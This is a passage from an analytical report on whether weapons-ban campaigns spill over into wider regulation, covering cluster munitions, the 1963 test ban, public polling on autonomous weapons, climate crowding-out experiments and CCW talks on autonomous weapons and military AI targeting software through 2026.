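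Guided bombs also killed many civilians in Yemen, but Britain kept supplying them. This fits the legitimation critique, though it may have another cause. Saudi Arabia had been a major customer of the British arms industry since the 1980s, and a British government would have had strong reasons to continue the sales even without the cluster munition ban. The permitted weapons also came under scrutiny. The Obama administration blocked a planned sale of bomb guidance kits in December 2016 because of civilian deaths, but the Trump administration reversed that decision the following year. In 2019 an English court found that British ministers had acted unlawfully by approving exports without properly assessing past violations. The government resumed licensing in 2020.

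Both countries thus responded faster to the stigma against cluster munitions than to civilian deaths from guided bombs. But the guided bombs became more controversial during the same years, and some of the organisations behind the cluster munition ban were also campaigning against using ordinary explosive weapons in towns. The evidence from Yemen suggests that a ban can leave permitted weapons under weaker restraints than banned ones, but it does not show that those restraints would have been stronger without the ban.

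### The test ban and the quiet that followed

Complacency works differently, because people can stop campaigning against the remaining weapons without approving of them. In the 1950s, nuclear tests in the atmosphere spread radioactive fallout around the world. Scientists found strontium-90, which the body takes up like calcium, in milk and in children's teeth. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) began in 1957 and had about 25,000 American members a year later. In Britain, tens of thousands of people joined the Easter marches of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND).

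On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It permits underground tests as long as radioactive debris stays within the testing country's borders. The three governments had discussed a complete ban, but the superpowers could not agree on inspections to distinguish underground tests from earthquakes. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

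The treaty ended most fallout, although France continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and China until 1980. Testing itself continued, according to figures based on the Arms Control Association's count.

| Years | American tests | Soviet tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1958 | 194 | 83 |
| 1959–1960 (voluntary pause) | 0 | 0 |
| 1961–1962 | 106 | 138 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 |
| 1964–1970 | 314 | 110 |
| 1971–1992 | 369 | 384 |

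The superpowers carried out about two-thirds of their nuclear tests after 1963. The United States averaged 45 a year from 1964 to 1970, compared with 14 a year up to 1958. The later average was still well below the country's 96 tests in 1962, and the superpowers might have tested just as often without a treaty.

There is direct evidence that the narrow ban protected underground testing. President Kennedy won the support of American military leaders by promising them a vigorous underground programme, well-funded weapons laboratories and readiness to resume atmospheric tests if the Soviet Union broke the treaty. The Senate approved the treaty in September 1963 by 80 votes to 19. Kennedy had in effect committed to underground testing in order to ban the other kinds, which made a complete ban harder to propose later. Governments did not agree on one until 1996, and it has still not entered into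 force.

Public attention to nuclear war fell sharply. The historian Paul Boyer, in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), reports that 64 per cent of Americans named it as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 per cent in 1964. The subject soon disappeared from such surveys. By 1970 CND had only about 2,100 national members. Boyer partly blames the treaty, which he says created an illusion of reduced danger and put the explosions out of sight. Parents who had worried about strontium in milk no longer had that reason to attend meetings, although both superpowers were still building missiles.

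Other events can explain much of this decline. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 ended without war, and the superpowers set up a direct communications link the following summer, so people had reason to think the danger had fallen. The Vietnam War then became the peace movement's main concern. SANE itself organised a large march in Washington against the war in November 1965. But the war cannot explain the low figure in the 1964 survey, because the United States did not send its first ground combat units to Vietnam until March 1965.

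The movement in Britain was already declining before the treaty. The Labour Party had voted for unilateral nuclear disarmament in 1960 and reversed the decision a year later, and campaigners were divided over civil disobedience. The treaty probably sped up the decline. It seems to have mattered more in the United States, where the campaign had concentrated on fallout.

The lull lasted until the early 1980s, when a new arms race and talk of limited nuclear war revived public protest. CND grew to about 100,000 members by 1984. Regulation had continued despite the loss of public interest. Diplomats concluded treaties on outer space in 1967 and on the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, and the preamble of the second repeats the test ban's stated aim of ending all nuclear tests. But none of these agreements stopped the superpowers from enlarging their arsenals.

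Some of the campaigners also moved on to civilian technology. In 1958 the biologist Barry Commoner and other scientists and residents of St Louis founded the Committee for Nuclear Information, which collected baby teeth to measure strontium-90. After the treaty, the group widened its work to pesticides and air and water pollution. Its magazine, first called *Nuclear Information*, became *Scientist and Citizen* in 1964 and *Environment* in 1969.

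## Did the campaigns build public support for wider regulation?

Public concern about nuclear weapons fell sharply after the 1963 test ban, but a campaign against a weapon could also leave people more willing to regulate technology in general. It might make people aware of the weapon, turn them against it, or persuade them to support rules for the technology behind it. Only the last is spillover, and it doesn't follow from the other two. People may know about autonomous weapons and approve of them, or find it monstrous for a machine to kill and still see no need for rules on software that sorts job applications.

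### Opposition to autonomous weapons

The research company Ipsos ran the longest series of polls, working for Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. According to Human Rights Watch (2021), Ipsos told respondents in the question that the UN was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention.

In January 2017, 56 per cent of respondents opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons. Ipsos' *Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019) reported that 61 per cent were opposed across 26 countries in December 2018, though half of respondents in India were in favour. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) again found 61 per cent opposed, with 21 per cent in support, among 20,505 adults in 28 countries.

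Whether opposition to killer robots leads people to support wider regulation depends partly on their reasons for it. In Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021), 66 per cent of opponents said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. This objection doesn't apply to machines that don't kill. Fewer opponents said the weapons would be unaccountable (53 per cent) or worried about technical failures (42 per cent), but these concerns also apply to civilian software.

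A YouGov poll in ten European countries asked whether the respondent's country should "work towards an international ban" on killer robots, as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Europe poll supports killer robots ban* (2019). According to Swissinfo's *Most Swiss support ban on killer robots*, 13 per cent said no and 14 per cent gave no opinion, which leaves nearly three-quarters in favour.

It is harder to show that the campaign produced these views. Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans in 2013, the year the campaign began, and Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) reports that most already opposed the weapons, as did most of the military personnel in the sample. She also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" made people more likely to oppose the weapons, and it made no difference. She concluded on Duck of Minerva that campaigners were "channeling popular concern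 about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it." The five-point rise between 2017 and 2018 may be partly due to the campaign, but the first survey covered fewer countries and AI was in the news for many other reasons.

Films are another possible cause. Kevin Young and Carpenter tested their influence in a survey experiment published in 2018 and summarised it on the political science site Good Authority. People who had seen more films about dangerous armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Mentioning such films before the questions strengthened this pattern among the keenest viewers but had little effect on everyone else. People who were already wary may have chosen to watch more of these films.

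### How firm is the opposition?

The political scientist Michael Horowitz suspected that earlier surveys had asked about autonomous weapons without giving any context. In two experiments published in 2016, he told some Americans that other countries or armed groups were developing the weapons, or that using them would protect American troops. Support for the weapons rose in both cases. Carpenter objected that this was the wrong way to measure the public conscience, which humanitarian law treats as a guide where no treaty applies. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that her survey had been the starting point for his own.

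Carpenter's question measured what people think in principle, while Horowitz's experiments measured how easily a government might persuade them otherwise. Horowitz's results are more important for wider regulation, because opponents of almost any rule on AI can say that a rival country will ignore it.

A newer Gallup poll, from 2025, shows the same pattern. It found that 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39 per cent supported it. When respondents were asked to suppose that other nations had developed them first, support rose to 53 per cent. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) noted that American defence officials describe competition with China in much the same way.

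### Does the objection extend beyond the weapon?

The best evidence on this comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), which reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of nine countries including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also said how far they agreed with a set of statements, including that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

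The fully autonomous system was the least popular use in every country, and people with a stronger moral objection rated it lower. But this objection barely predicted approval of the six uses taken together. Its link with approval of the autonomous system alone was about eight times as strong. A general belief that AI benefits society predicted approval much better. People who saw more risks in AI were slightly more favourable to its military use, perhaps because they feared that rivals would get it first.

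This is evidence against spillover from autonomous weapons to military AI as a whole. It is weaker evidence about campaigns, because Jungherr and colleagues surveyed people only once and asked whether uses of AI were appropriate, not whether governments should restrict them. Their results also suggest that influence may run in the opposite direction, from people's everyday experience of AI to their views of it in war.

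CISSM (2025), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, asked about weapons and civilian regulation in one survey. Majorities of both Republicans and Democrats favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons and five proposals in Congress for regulating AI at home. But the people who support the treaty may not be the same people who support domestic regulation. If 60 per cent support each measure, as few as 20 per cent may support both. Even a large overlap could come from a general distrust of AI that people had before they heard of the campaign.

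In early 2026 a dispute over a commercial product raised both subjects at once. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Three polls followed the dispute:

- ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), based on 1,976 adults, found that 53 per cent thought companies should be free to restrict such uses. Another 29 per cent wanted to require full access for the military.
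- Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found that a plurality of 1,541 registered voters supported companies' freedom to set limits.
- ARI's *Three quarters of Americans support limits on AI surveillance, autonomous weapons* (2026) surveyed 2,200 adults for an advocacy group that works on AI policy. Asked what the government should do if a company refused, 41 per cent chose negotiating limits or safeguards, 12 per cent would require the company to allow the uses, and 31 per cent were unsure, according to ARI.

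The questions on company limits combined weapons with surveillance, so the answers don't show which one mattered to people. Supporting a company's right to refuse is also different from supporting a law. And 56 per cent of the people ITIF polled had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

Support for regulating AI in general is high and has grown. In October 2026 Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and 12 per cent wanted less. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 86 per cent favoured independent safety standards for AI companies.

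Public support for regulation has more obvious explanations than the weapons campaign. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), written for the polling centre AP-NORC, reported that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported concern about jobs, along with a wish to slow AI development but not stop it. Weapons campaigners have used the phrase "human control" for years and may have helped to spread it. But people who fear losing their jobs to AI, or losing control of it, have reason to want regulation even if they have never thought about autonomous weapons.

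### What climate experiments found about crowding out

Polls cannot show whether a narrow measure makes people less interested in a wider one. The closest experiments are on climate policy, and they tested whether small steps weaken support for big ones.

In six experiments published in 2019, American researchers asked people whether they would introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some participants could only accept or reject the tax. Others could also choose a "nudge" that would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. They could choose both.

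| Version of the experiment | Participants | Support for the tax without the nudge | Support with the nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat with new participants | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat, stressing the tax's cost to consumers | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Second repeat, stressing the cost | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Same, but with a nudge about pensions | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Participants decided on the nudge before the tax | 409 | 61% | 43% |

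The two smallest drops, of eight or nine points, could be due to chance. Across all the climate comparisons, the average effect was 0.30 standard deviations, which is modest but would matter in a close vote. Even among 641 graduates of a public policy school, support for the tax was about 17 points lower when they considered the nudge first.

The researchers also found ways to remove the effect. In the last experiment, putting the nudge first lowered support for the tax from 70 to 60 per cent. Support recovered to 72 per cent when people learned how little the nudge would reduce emissions, and to 73 per cent when they learned that the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes. The nudge stayed popular throughout. People seem to have hoped that it would spare them a costly policy, and to have given up this hope when they had better information or the tax looked cheaper.

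Seth Werfel, then a graduate student at Stanford, tested whether people's own efforts affect their support for government action. Japan had urged households to save electricity after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Werfel surveyed about 12,000 people there and gave half of them a checklist of energy-saving actions to tick. Those given the checklist were about 13 per cent less likely to support a higher carbon tax, according to Stanford University's *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (2017). A checklist with a single easy action had no effect. The published paper, *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), covers more than 14,000 participants in all and attributes the result to a feeling that enough progress had already been made.

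Later attempts to reproduce this had mixed results. Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, gave Americans a similar checklist. In their first study, of 3,182 people, the checklist reduced support for a carbon tax by 0.16 standard deviations when the researchers described the tax as a cost to individuals, but had no significant effect when they described it as a cost to industry. In their second study, of 1,599 people, 45 per cent supported the tax after the checklist and 50 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Support was 57 per cent among people who also wrote about how their actions reflected their values and identity. Across both studies, the checklist alone had a small negative effect on support, about 0.12 standard deviations.

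*Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) found no crowding out. Participants, 303 in Iran and groups of 308 and about 625 in Australia, saw different mixes of lifestyle changes and government policies. Their support for government policies was much the same whichever mix they saw. Other studies have found the effect, including *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (Knook and colleagues, 2022), which looked at New Zealand's farming sector. *Costly Distractions* (Hagmann, Liao and colleagues) suggests that the two kinds of solution compete for limited attention. Crowding out happens in some conditions, but it is usually small and fairly easy to prevent.

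### How far this applies to weapons bans

The effect should be weaker for a weapons ban than for a nudge. A ban requires nothing of ordinary voters, so they can't feel that they have already done their share. The cost of regulating AI also seems likely to fall mainly on companies, and the checklist did not measurably reduce support when the cost fell on industry. That could change if people came to believe that regulation would make popular products more expensive or worse.

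A ban could also crowd out more support for wider regulation than a nudge does, because a binding law with a signing ceremony looks much more like a finished solution than a default electricity contract does.

In the pension experiment, a nudge reduced support for the carbon tax only when both dealt with the same problem. This suggests that if people see killer robots and hiring software as separate subjects, a ban on killer robots would not make them complacent about hiring software, but would also be unlikely to make them keener to regulate it. If campaigners persuaded the public that the two belong to a single problem called AI, both spillover and crowding out would become more likely.

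The way campaigners present a ban may determine whether it builds public support for wider regulation or crowds it out. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) advises describing small actions as steps towards a higher goal. The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention did something similar when they called it a first possible step, although their audience was other governments.

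### An experiment that would test it directly

None of the climate experiments involved weapons. A direct test would divide people at random into four groups:

1. The first reads an article on an unrelated subject.
2. The second reads about autonomous weapons and the campaign against them.
3. The third reads the same article, with an added paragraph in which governments agree to a ban.
4. The fourth reads that version too, but it describes the ban as the first step towards wider rules for AI.

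Everyone would then say whether they supported rules for military decision-support systems and a licensing scheme for civilian image-recognition software, with the likely cost to consumers stated. A question on an unrelated technology, such as pesticides, would show whether the articles had increased support for regulation in general. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the campaign, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of winning. The fourth group would show whether a reminder of unfinished work prevents complacency.

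Researchers would need about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the pooled one that Sparkman and colleagues found. No such treaty exists, so they would also have to present the ban as hypothetical or tell participants the truth afterwards.

Reading an article for five minutes is a poor substitute for exposure to a decade-long campaign, so researchers should question the same people again weeks later. They could also study real events. In November 2026, for example, CCW members set a deadline of late 2028 for a draft instrument on autonomous weapons. Researchers could survey people now and survey them again after the deadline, then compare those who had heard the outcome with those who had not. The first survey would show whether the two groups' views on civilian AI already differed.

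## Has the autonomous weapons campaign widened into rules for military AI?

In November 2026 the members of the CCW agreed to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons by the end of 2028, which will be fifteen years after they first agreed to discuss the subject. Armies have meanwhile put AI to many other uses, including software that proposes bombing targets. Since 2023 governments have opened several wider discussions of military AI, as supporters of narrow campaigns would hope. But none of these discussions has produced a binding rule, and the talks on autonomous weapons are only one possible reason they began.

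### From a human rights report to a draft text

Autonomous weapons reached the UN as a human rights issue in 2013, when Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, presented a report on them to the Human Rights Council. Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* describes an effort to move the subject from the General Assembly's human rights committee to its disarmament committee, where sixteen countries supported taking it up in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Members could add a new protocol to the convention, and its consensus rule mattered to governments that did not want a majority to decide. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, CCW members agreed in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts.

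Three informal meetings took place between 2014 and 2016, and a formal group of governmental experts (GGE) began work in 2017. For years the group could discuss the weapons but had no mandate to draft anything. In 2019 it agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them.

By the review conference of December 2021, dozens of governments wanted negotiations. The ICRC had already proposed banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and regulating the rest strictly enough to keep humans in control (Human Rights Watch, 2021). Klare (2022) reported that the conference ended without a conclusive agreement.

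In 2023, members gave the group a stronger mandate, asking it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus. They left open whether the instrument would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024, wrote a draft and revised it as the talks went on. The experts met formally for thirty days over three years.

Support for the draft grew. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reported that 42 states issued a joint statement in September 2025 calling the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 such states. Seventy of them belonged to the CCW, a little over half of its members.

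### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to a preparatory meeting the following week, and the discussion appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The agreed elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon system is, confirm that humanitarian law applies to it, and include related prohibitions. They require human judgement and control so that attacks comply with that law. They also set out ways to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life and deal with responsibility when something goes wrong. The elements are not binding, and Turkey put on record that they create no new legal obligations.

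Consensus required weaker rules. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August, endorsed the draft as a basis for negotiations but identified two serious gaps. The draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people. It also dropped an earlier rule that limited the weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. In the ICRC's example, an army may lawfully attack a civilian bus while it carries soldiers, but the bus may have returned to civilian use by the time an autonomous weapon strikes it. A warship is much less likely to switch to civilian use.

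Delegates weakened the text further in the last week. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how people should exercise control. France listed other unfinished subjects, including how to test the weapons and when a modified weapon needs another legal review. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless described the text as good enough to start negotiating.

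### The review conference

The governments had just agreed on the elements, but they differed on what to do with them. Their statements at the September meeting and Jurist's account of the November conference show the main positions.

| Government | View of new law | What it wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Existing law is enough, and each state should decide how to exercise human control | More discussion in the CCW |
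| United States | Preferred voluntary norms | Several more years of expert work, with subgroups on legal and technical questions |
| China | Supported developing rules within the CCW | A mandate acceptable to everyone |
| India | Wary of stigmatising the technology or hindering research | More time for discussion, with no parallel sets of rules |
| France | Prohibit some systems and regulate others | Preferably a negotiation, but open to compromise |
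| Switzerland | Binding rules, possibly combined with political commitments | Negotiations |
| Austria | Binding rules | Negotiations, because more discussion would settle nothing |

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The African members of the CCW had also declared support for a binding instrument. Because the CCW decides by consensus, opposition from Russia and the United States was enough to stop them.

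The compromise of 21 November postponed the question of whether the new instrument will be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted. The group has moved from discussing the weapons, to listing what an instrument might contain, to writing one. But it will need consensus again in 2028, when any member can refuse to make the text binding.

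Campaigners' counts can make the majority for a treaty look larger or smaller than it is. Automated Decision Research has recorded 130 states, including some outside the CCW, that have at some time expressed general support for a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 halfway through the November conference. Its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, describes all of them as supporters, while Jurist describes them as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The 76 states that accepted the expert group's text as a basis for negotiations had made the most specific commitment, although some had not explicitly said that the result should be binding.

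### Did campaigners copy the wrong model?

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists, argued in 2020 that the campaign was unlikely to win a binding treaty in the CCW. In their view, it had copied a strategy from earlier weapons campaigns that did not suit autonomous weapons. They compared autonomous weapons with blinding lasers and landmines, looking at how campaigners presented each issue, which governments and organisations they won over, and which forum they used.

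Opponents of blinding lasers and landmines could explain the harm in a few words. Blindness is familiar and widely feared. Landmine campaigners had hospital figures and photographs of people who had lost limbs, as well as evidence that mines kept farmers off their land and were less useful to armies than generals believed.

Both campaigns also had influential governments leading them, Sweden and France on lasers and Canada on landmines. Support for a landmine ban had already built up when Canada took the talks out of the CCW.

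Rosert and Sauer thought autonomous weapons were different mainly because autonomy is a function, not a type of weapon. An army can add it to almost any weapon and use it for some tasks but not others. An autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely piloted one. Autonomy also leaves no characteristic wound, so campaigners had neither pictures of victims nor injury statistics. The phrase "killer robots" attracted journalists but made the problem sound like science fiction, which helped opponents call the talks premature.

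The legal case was less secure too. Campaigners had argued that autonomous weapons, like landmines, would be unable to tell civilians from soldiers. Landmines will always have this flaw, but better software might make autonomous weapons at least as accurate as remotely controlled ones, and the argument could then count in their favour. Rosert and Sauer also noted that only 30 governments, mostly from the Global South, supported a ban in 2020, and that no country had taken the leading role that Canada and Norway once played.

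They did not reject everything the campaign had inherited. Raising awareness, teaching diplomats about the technology and building a coalition seemed as useful as before. They recommended changing the rest:

- **The argument** should rest on human dignity. Letting a machine decide whom to kill treats people as objects, however accurately it does so.
- **The rule** should be a duty to keep weapons under human control. Diplomats could then avoid having to define a forbidden class of weapon.
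- **The forum** should remain the CCW, but supporters should challenge its habit of deciding by consensus. The convention does not strictly require consensus, so members could in theory vote.

Both comparison cases ended in a treaty, which limits what the study can prove. Including a failed campaign with a simple message and a sympathetic government might have shown that these advantages matter less than they seem to. Rosert and Sauer accept that their method cannot rank the factors behind a campaign's success.

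### How their forecast has held up

The prediction that the campaign's original strategy would not soon produce a treaty was correct, since the conferences of 2021 and 2026 both failed to authorise negotiations on one. But this is weak evidence that the campaign's arguments were the obstacle. Russia sees military advantages in autonomous weapons and no need for new restrictions, and a better argument might not have changed its position.

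Their diagnosis of the definition problem has stronger support. The experts did not agree on a description of the weapons until September 2026, and the American delegation said this had taken so long partly because the technology kept changing. By contrast, the negotiators of the laser protocol settled their definition at a single conference.

The duty of human control has also become central to the talks. The agreed elements include it, and even Russia calls human control important, though it wants each state to decide what the term means. Rosert and Sauer cannot take all the credit, because the campaign began asking for such a duty in 2019 and the British organisation Article 36 had promoted "meaningful human control" for several years before that.

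The argument from dignity has been less successful with diplomats. The elements justify human control as a way of complying with the law of war, and Panama complained that ethical considerations were missing from the report. The ban on targeting people, which follows most directly from an appeal to dignity, is also missing. Rosert and Sauer expected the public to respond strongly to the moral objection, and the Ipsos polls suggest that people did, but their response has not persuaded the governments whose consent the CCW requires.

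Nobody has tested their advice on voting. In September 2026, 70 of the CCW's 128 members were ready to negotiate on the text, which was a simple majority but short of the 86 needed for two-thirds. A vote would not have bound the states that lost it, because a CCW protocol applies only to members that accept it. Supporters could have had a treaty without Russia or the United States, much as they could by leaving the CCW.

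Moving the talks to another forum has become more realistic since 2020. Rosert and Sauer thought this would be premature without a critical mass of about a third of the world's states and a government prepared to lead. Support now goes well beyond a third, and Austria has led resolutions on the subject in the General Assembly. Yet some supporters of a treaty still oppose moving. South Africa wanted a clear mandate to negotiate but warned in September that spreading the talks over several forums would deepen divisions.

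### Why targeting software falls outside the talks

A decision-support system can do much of the preparation for an attack. It may combine phone records, drone video and satellite images, mark a building or a person as a possible target, and suggest a weapon. An officer then approves or rejects the suggestion, and a person launches any approved attack.

The talks don't cover systems whose attacks a person must approve. The expert group's description includes only systems that can find and strike a target without an operator stepping in. Its December 2025 draft specifies that a system still counts if a person set the target parameters beforehand (CCW GGE, 2025). A missile that searches an area for a type of radar is therefore autonomous, even though an officer chose the radar type. Software that names a house as a target falls outside the description if an officer has to approve the attack,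 even if that officer barely looks at the evidence.

The distinction is clear in theory, but it may not reflect how much thought a person puts into an attack. SIPRI reports an argument that decision-support systems raise many of the same legal and ethical concerns and already fall within the group's mandate, which refers to emerging technologies "in the area of" lethal autonomous weapons. According to SIPRI, diplomats hesitated to include these systems because the group had taken years to agree even on a working description, and adding software that only advises people could have sent it "back to square one".

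The final wording may again cover some of this software. Sari (2026), in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon, while the agreed text covers weapons and components "operating together". The chair told delegates that the meaning was the same, but Sari doubts it. In a modern network, a sensor may spot a vehicle, a program elsewhere may classify it and a third system may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. The description depends on what a combination can do, so the program might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could supply data to one.

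If so, states might have to examine such programs under Article 36, the duty to review new weapons, which the ICRC's failed medical criteria helped to revive. This would extend regulation into military software, but not to programs that only advise people. Sari finds it unclear whether the delegates intended any extension.

### What is known about Gaza and Iran

Israel's army has acknowledged using a system called the Gospel, which helps analysts produce targets quickly. In April 2024 six unnamed intelligence officers told the Israeli magazine +972 that a second system, Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database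 for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to verify each target independently.

The use of software to help choose targets in Gaza is well established, but how carefully people checked its suggestions is disputed. No public record shows how many civilians died because the software made an error and how many died because commanders accepted a high risk to civilians.

In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, American forces used Maven, a system made by Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that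 its software was at fault.

The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike on the school. Even if the software contributed to the error, the CCW's draft on autonomous weapons would not have applied to a strike that a person had approved.

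### The wider discussions

Governments began to discuss military AI as a whole in February 2023, when the Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 governments, including China and the United States, endorsed a general call for responsible use. At the summit, the United States also announced its own political declaration on military AI and autonomy. Governments that join the declaration promise, among other things, to test their systems, train their users and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An early version also included keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, but the version opened for signature that November did not.

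| Discussion | Subject | Legal force | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM summits, from 2023 | All military AI | Voluntary | About 60 governments in 2023, 61 in 2024, 35 in 2026 |
| US political declaration, 2023 | Military AI and autonomy | Voluntary | Nearly 60 governments by the end of 2024, without China or Russia |
| General Assembly resolutions, from 2023 | Autonomous weapons | Recommendations | 164 states in the first committee vote |
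| General Assembly resolutions, from 2024 | Military AI, mainly uses other than autonomous weapons | Recommendations | A large majority, with Russia opposed |
| US–Chinese talks, 2026 | AI in general, including human control | No published agreement on military decisions | Two governments |

The summits have lost support as they have become more specific. China declined to endorse the document from the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the result. China and the United States did not.

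The General Assembly has dealt with autonomous weapons and military AI in separate resolutions. Austria and 43 co-sponsors tabled a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and a second in 2024 set up consultations in New York. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the resolution on military AI in 2024. It asked the UN secretary-general to collect governments' views, with a focus on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. SIPRI notes that China abstained on it in committee. These resolutions put decision-support systems on the UN's agenda, but they do not oblige armies to change how they use such systems.

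The United States and China, the two strongest military powers in AI, have also held talks. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Axios, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents after a summit in September 2026. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

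The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. The commitment would in principle cover decision-support systems as well as weapons, but most armies could say they already meet it, since an officer who approves a list of targets is involved in the decision. That same month in Geneva, the United States opposed a mandate for binding rules on autonomous weapons.

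### Did the weapons talks open the way or take up the time?

The CCW talks may have trained the people who then took on military AI as a whole. Autonomous weapons were a major topic at the first REAIM summit, and the ICRC counted the summit among the signs of momentum towards rules for such weapons. The same governments have also been active in both fields. The Netherlands hosted the first summit and later chaired the CCW expert group. South Korea, which hosted the second, was one of three countries to speak ten or more times in the formal meetings of the group's final session, according to Automated Decision Research.

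The order of events fits this reading less well. In den Bosch became chair in 2024, after the summit in The Hague, so the Netherlands may have applied experience from the wider discussion to the narrower one. Other causes could also have led to the summits. Armies were buying more AI, and the war in Ukraine had drawn attention to military drones and software. The Pentagon had adopted its own ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and these are a likelier source for the American declaration than the talks in Geneva. A list of the officials who drafted the summit documents, with their earlier postings, would be better evidence of a link than the overlap between countries.

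The campaign may also have widened the discussion by giving its opponents a reason to offer an alternative. A government that opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons can point to voluntary standards for all military AI to show that it takes the problem seriously. The United States launched its declaration while resisting a treaty, which fits this explanation. If campaign pressure prompted the declaration, that would count as spillover, although campaigners did not get the binding rules they wanted.

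The opposite reading is that the weapons talks took up a decade of effort while armies adopted targeting software without any new rules. SIPRI describes four trade-offs that help judge this claim.

A wider agenda would have covered more of what armies do, but it would have left less time for each subject. The experts needed thirty days of formal meetings over three years to agree on non-binding elements for one kind of weapon. They probably would not have finished sooner if the agenda had also included human rights, the risk of escalation and decision-support systems.

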